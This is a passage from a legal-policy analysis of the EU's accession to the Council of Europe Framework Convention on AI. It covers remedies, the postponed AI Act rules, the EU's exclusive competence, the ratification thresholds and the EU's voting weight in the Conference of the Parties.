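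De Conca sees no "major legal conflicts" but predicts friction. Her example is a gap rather than a conflict, because the Act does not stop a national court from awarding damages. EU data protection law fills part of that gap by entitling people to compensation for unlawful use of their personal data, including images of their faces. Her objection is therefore stronger against the AI Act alone than against the EU's plan as a whole. It still applies where the harm does not come from misuse of personal data. Article 14 of the treaty requires no remedies beyond those that a party's international obligations already demand, which weakens her objection only somewhat.

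### Does postponing the AI Act open a gap?

The EU has postponed the Act's rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to August 2028. These rules include many of the requirements the EU is relying on to implement the treaty, such as risk management, documentation and the fundamental rights assessment.

The delay does not breach the treaty today, because the treaty is not yet in force. Four more signatories must ratify it first, including at least three Council of Europe states. If the last of the four ratified in December 2026, the treaty would enter into force on 1 April 2027. It would then bind the EU for eight months before the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems applied, and for sixteen months before the rules for AI in regulated products did. Later ratification would shorten both periods.

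The EU would still have some relevant law in the meantime. The AI Act's prohibitions and most of its transparency rules already apply. Data protection law requires an impact assessment when processing personal data is likely to pose a high risk to people, which would cover much of the software used to screen job applicants or benefit claims. But that assessment is narrower than the one required by Article 16 of the treaty, under which parties must also consider effects on democracy and the rule of law. The duty to carry out the data protection assessment also falls on the organisation that decides how to use the data, which is often not the company that built the system.

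A temporary gap is therefore possible, but other parties might never object to it. If the treaty entered into force in April 2027, the EU would have until April 2029 to submit its first report to the Conference of the Parties. By then, all the postponed rules should have been in operation for at least eight months.

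## Why did the EU sign for its member states, and what follows from that?

In May 2024, before the treaty opened for signature, Penninckx described the EU on a slide as a major participant in the negotiations, "representing its 27 member states and negotiating on their behalf". He did not say whether the EU would join the treaty in place of countries such as France and Germany. It did, because the member states accepted that EU law gave the EU the sole power to join.

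His description of the talks is fair but simplifies who took part. In November 2022 EU governments authorised the European Commission to negotiate for the EU, which is a legal person separate from its members. The member states kept their own seats, and Germany and Spain, for example, sent delegations. The Council of Europe says its 46 member states drafted the text, with the EU among the other participants. According to the Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), the Commission consulted a working party of national officials in Brussels when preparing the EU's negotiating positions.

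### Why the EU alone could join

EU countries can normally make their own treaties, but not when a treaty could interfere with rules the EU has already made for all of them. If France promised Japan by treaty to apply looser checks to hiring software, for example, the AI Act would no longer work the same way across the EU. Article 3(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), one of the EU's founding treaties, therefore gives the EU the sole power to conclude an agreement that "may affect common rules or alter their scope". Lawyers call this power exclusive external competence.

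EU law only has to cover the agreement's area "to a large extent", not match the agreement completely. The Commission takes this test from the EU's Court of Justice and cites, among other cases, a judgment on another Council of Europe convention, about broadcasters' rights, and an opinion on a treaty that makes books available to blind people. In both, the Court found that the power belonged to the EU alone.

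For AI, the common rules are mainly those of the AI Act. They were very new when Penninckx spoke, since national ministers approved the Act on the same day, 21 May 2024. The Commission and the Council of the European Union relied on these TFEU articles:

| TFEU article | What it provides | Its role here |
|---|---|---|
| 216(1) | The EU may make agreements that are likely to affect its common rules | Basis for negotiating |
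| 218(3) | The Council authorises talks and names the negotiator | Made the Commission the negotiator |
| 3(2) | The EU alone may conclude such agreements | Reason member states do not join |
| 114 | The EU may harmonise national laws for the internal market | Main legal basis of the AI Act, reused for the treaty |
| 218(5) | The Council authorises signature | Decision of August 2024 |
| 218(6)(a)(v) | The Council concludes the agreement once Parliament consents | Decision of April 2026 |
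| 218(9) | The Council sets the EU's position in treaty bodies that adopt legally effective acts | Future meetings of the Conference of the Parties |

Article 114 is an odd basis for joining a human rights treaty because it concerns the internal market. The Commission reasoned that the treaty and the AI Act have the same scope and consistent aims, so the article on which the Act is based could also support joining the treaty.

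Two governments disputed the claim that the EU had sole power. In a statement annexed to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2024), Portugal said that the treaty dealt partly with shared powers, particularly on matters outside the AI Act. It gave the example of national security, which EU law reserves to each member state, and noted that the treaty only partly exempts such activities. Italy made a similar argument a year later, in the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025), and added that member states need domestic legislation to implement the AI Act fully.

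Italy's second point is weaker. Countries often have to pass laws to carry out EU rules, for instance to set up an authority, but the rules are still common to all of them. The point about national security is harder to dismiss. Suppose a French intelligence service used facial recognition in a way that the United Kingdom thought unlawful, and both the EU and the United Kingdom were parties to the treaty. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security, and France itself would not be a party to the treaty. The Council of the European Union has also told the Commission not to take any position on such activities in the Conference of the Parties. Nobody at the Conference could answer for France, although France would still be bound by the European Convention on Human Rights.

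Under the "large extent" test, a gap of this size probably does not defeat the EU's claim. But governments limited the claim's value as a precedent by deciding that the division of powers must be assessed afresh for any amendment to the treaty and any future agreement on AI.

### From signature to ratification

The Commission proposed on 26 June 2024 that the EU sign. National governments approved this by written procedure on 28 August, eight days before the ceremony, with 24 in favour, three abstaining and none against. The published result does not name the three that abstained. In the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the signing, on behalf of the European Union* (2024), governments also made substantial additions to the Commission's draft, including passages on national security and the EU's voting rights.

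Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the Commission, represented the EU at the signing in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, according to *The European Commission signs historic Council of Europe Framework Convention* (2024), a notice from the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service. The signature alone did not bind the EU, so a second round of approvals followed. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), dated 3 June, asked governments to "conclude" the treaty, meaning to agree to be bound by it. In July all 27 governments, including Italy's despite its statement, voted to request the European Parliament's consent.

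Under the consent procedure, the European Parliament can accept or reject a treaty but cannot change it. Parliament consented to the convention on 11 March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. The Council adopted the final decision on 21 April, and the EU ratified the convention on 15 May.

### What this means for France or Germany

France and Germany do not ratify the treaty themselves, so their parliaments do not vote on ratification. Under Article 216(2) TFEU, agreements that the EU concludes bind its member states as well as its institutions. A French ministry that uses AI therefore has to respect the treaty as part of EU law, mostly by following the AI Act and the EU's other rules. As the party to the treaty, the EU submits one report to the Conference of the Parties instead of 27 national ones. Council of Europe members help pay for the Conference through the organisation's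 ordinary budget, but the EU is not a member, so it has to contribute separately.

Jasper Finke, a legal officer in Germany's justice ministry who headed the country's delegation to the CAI, said at EuroDIG on 12 May 2025 that "there will be no signature or ratifications from EU member states", according to EuroDIG's machine-made transcript. He was speaking personally, not for the German government, but his statement matches the Council of Europe's official list, which shows the EU as the only party and no EU member state among the signatories.

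Finke also said that the EU had signed on behalf of its 27 member states, much as Penninckx had said of the negotiations. This is shorthand, because the Council of the EU authorised a signature on behalf of the EU itself. If the EU had signed and ratified as an agent for each country, the treaty would now have 27 parties instead of one and would probably be in force.

Some reports have missed this. GPPi's *Anchoring Global AI Governance* recommends swift ratification "by both the EU and its member states", although it says elsewhere that the EU would ratify on behalf of them all. European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the treaty as accessible to EU member states. The treaty's text is open to every Council of Europe member, but EU law prevents EU member states from joining without the EU's permission. The headline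 is also out of date, since the EU had signed eighteen months earlier.

### Three ratifications from nineteen countries

The treaty can enter into force only after five signatories, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe, have ratified it (Article 30, in the text published by the Council of the EU). The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is neither a state nor a member of the Council of Europe.

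Because the 27 EU countries are not joining individually, the three ratifications by Council of Europe members that the convention needs to enter into force must come from the other 19 members. Fifteen of those have signed, including the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Andorra and San Marino. Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye have not.

Four more ratifications are therefore needed, and at most one of the four can come from outside Europe. Ratification by Norway, Iceland, Moldova and Ukraine would bring the treaty into force, but ratification by Canada, Israel, Japan and Uruguay would not, even though it would also bring the total to five.

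None of the fifteen has ratified, according to Overheid.nl's list, whose latest entry is Albania's signature in June 2026. The treaty will enter into force three to four months after both conditions are met. GPPi's December 2025 brief described the treaty as likely to reach the threshold. That is still plausible with fifteen candidates, but progress has been slow. The brief called US ratification highly unlikely under the Trump administration and warned that other states might follow the US example.

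The EU's decision to join alone has made the threshold harder to reach. Otherwise, any three EU countries could have met the second condition by ratifying, and with the EU's own ratification, only one more would have been needed.

### One vote or twenty-seven

The treaty does not set how many votes each party has in the Conference of the Parties. Instead, the Conference must adopt its own rules of procedure by consensus within twelve months of the treaty entering into force.

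The EU wants 27 votes, one for each member state. The Commission would cast them together, following a common position. Each member state could send one representative with the EU delegation, and the Council would help form every position, including informal ones.

If the EU cannot get 27 votes, governments expect the Commission to propose that member states be allowed to join alongside it. In August 2024 the Commission promised only to "consider other appropriate courses of action", but in its June 2025 proposal it said it would propose joint membership. This fallback is unlikely to help the treaty enter into force, because the Conference settles its rules only after that.

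The number of votes would make a large difference. The table assumes that every other party has one vote.

| Parties | EU share with 27 votes | EU share with one vote |
|---|---|---|
| The EU and four others, the minimum | 27 of 31 (87%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| All 21 current signatories | 27 of 47 (57%) | 1 of 21 (5%) |
| Those 21 and the four remaining non-EU members of the Council of Europe | 27 of 51 (53%) | 1 of 25 (4%) |

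With a single vote, the EU would have no more voting power than San Marino. France and Italy both said that the EU's interests would not be properly defended unless it received either 27 votes or separate membership for its states. Portugal also considered the 27 votes crucial. The Council argues for voting as one because AI changes quickly and needs a coherent framework that can apply worldwide, which would be harder to build if EU countries contradicted one another.

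With 27 votes, however, the EU could win any simple-majority vote alone, even if every current signatory joined. GPPi warns against letting the treaty look like a purely European project, and a permanent EU majority would reinforce that impression. Fairchild had already remarked on the EU's weight in the negotiations. The GPPi brief also cautions that strict reporting standards could deter countries from joining, and an EU with most of the votes could impose them.

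The risk that the EU will dominate the Conference is real but limited. Its 27 member states would have had the same number of votes if they had joined separately, though they might sometimes have disagreed. The Conference could also require a two-thirds majority. If all 21 signatories became parties, the EU would then need at least five votes from others. The Conference mainly issues recommendations and cannot amend the treaty by itself. The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers must approve any amendment, and every party must then accept it.

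France was also concerned about whether national governments could keep control of what the Commission does in their name. It asked for regular and full information about the Conference's discussions, and enough time for delegations to negotiate common positions. It also wanted the Commission to reflect the Council's decisions faithfully. The Council's decision meets much of this by involving governments in every position and giving each a place in the delegation. But it sets no deadlines for sharing information, so a lot will depend on how the Commission behaves.

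The EU cannot decide alone whether it gets its 27 votes. The rules need consensus, so any one of the first parties could refuse, including a country as small as Andorra.
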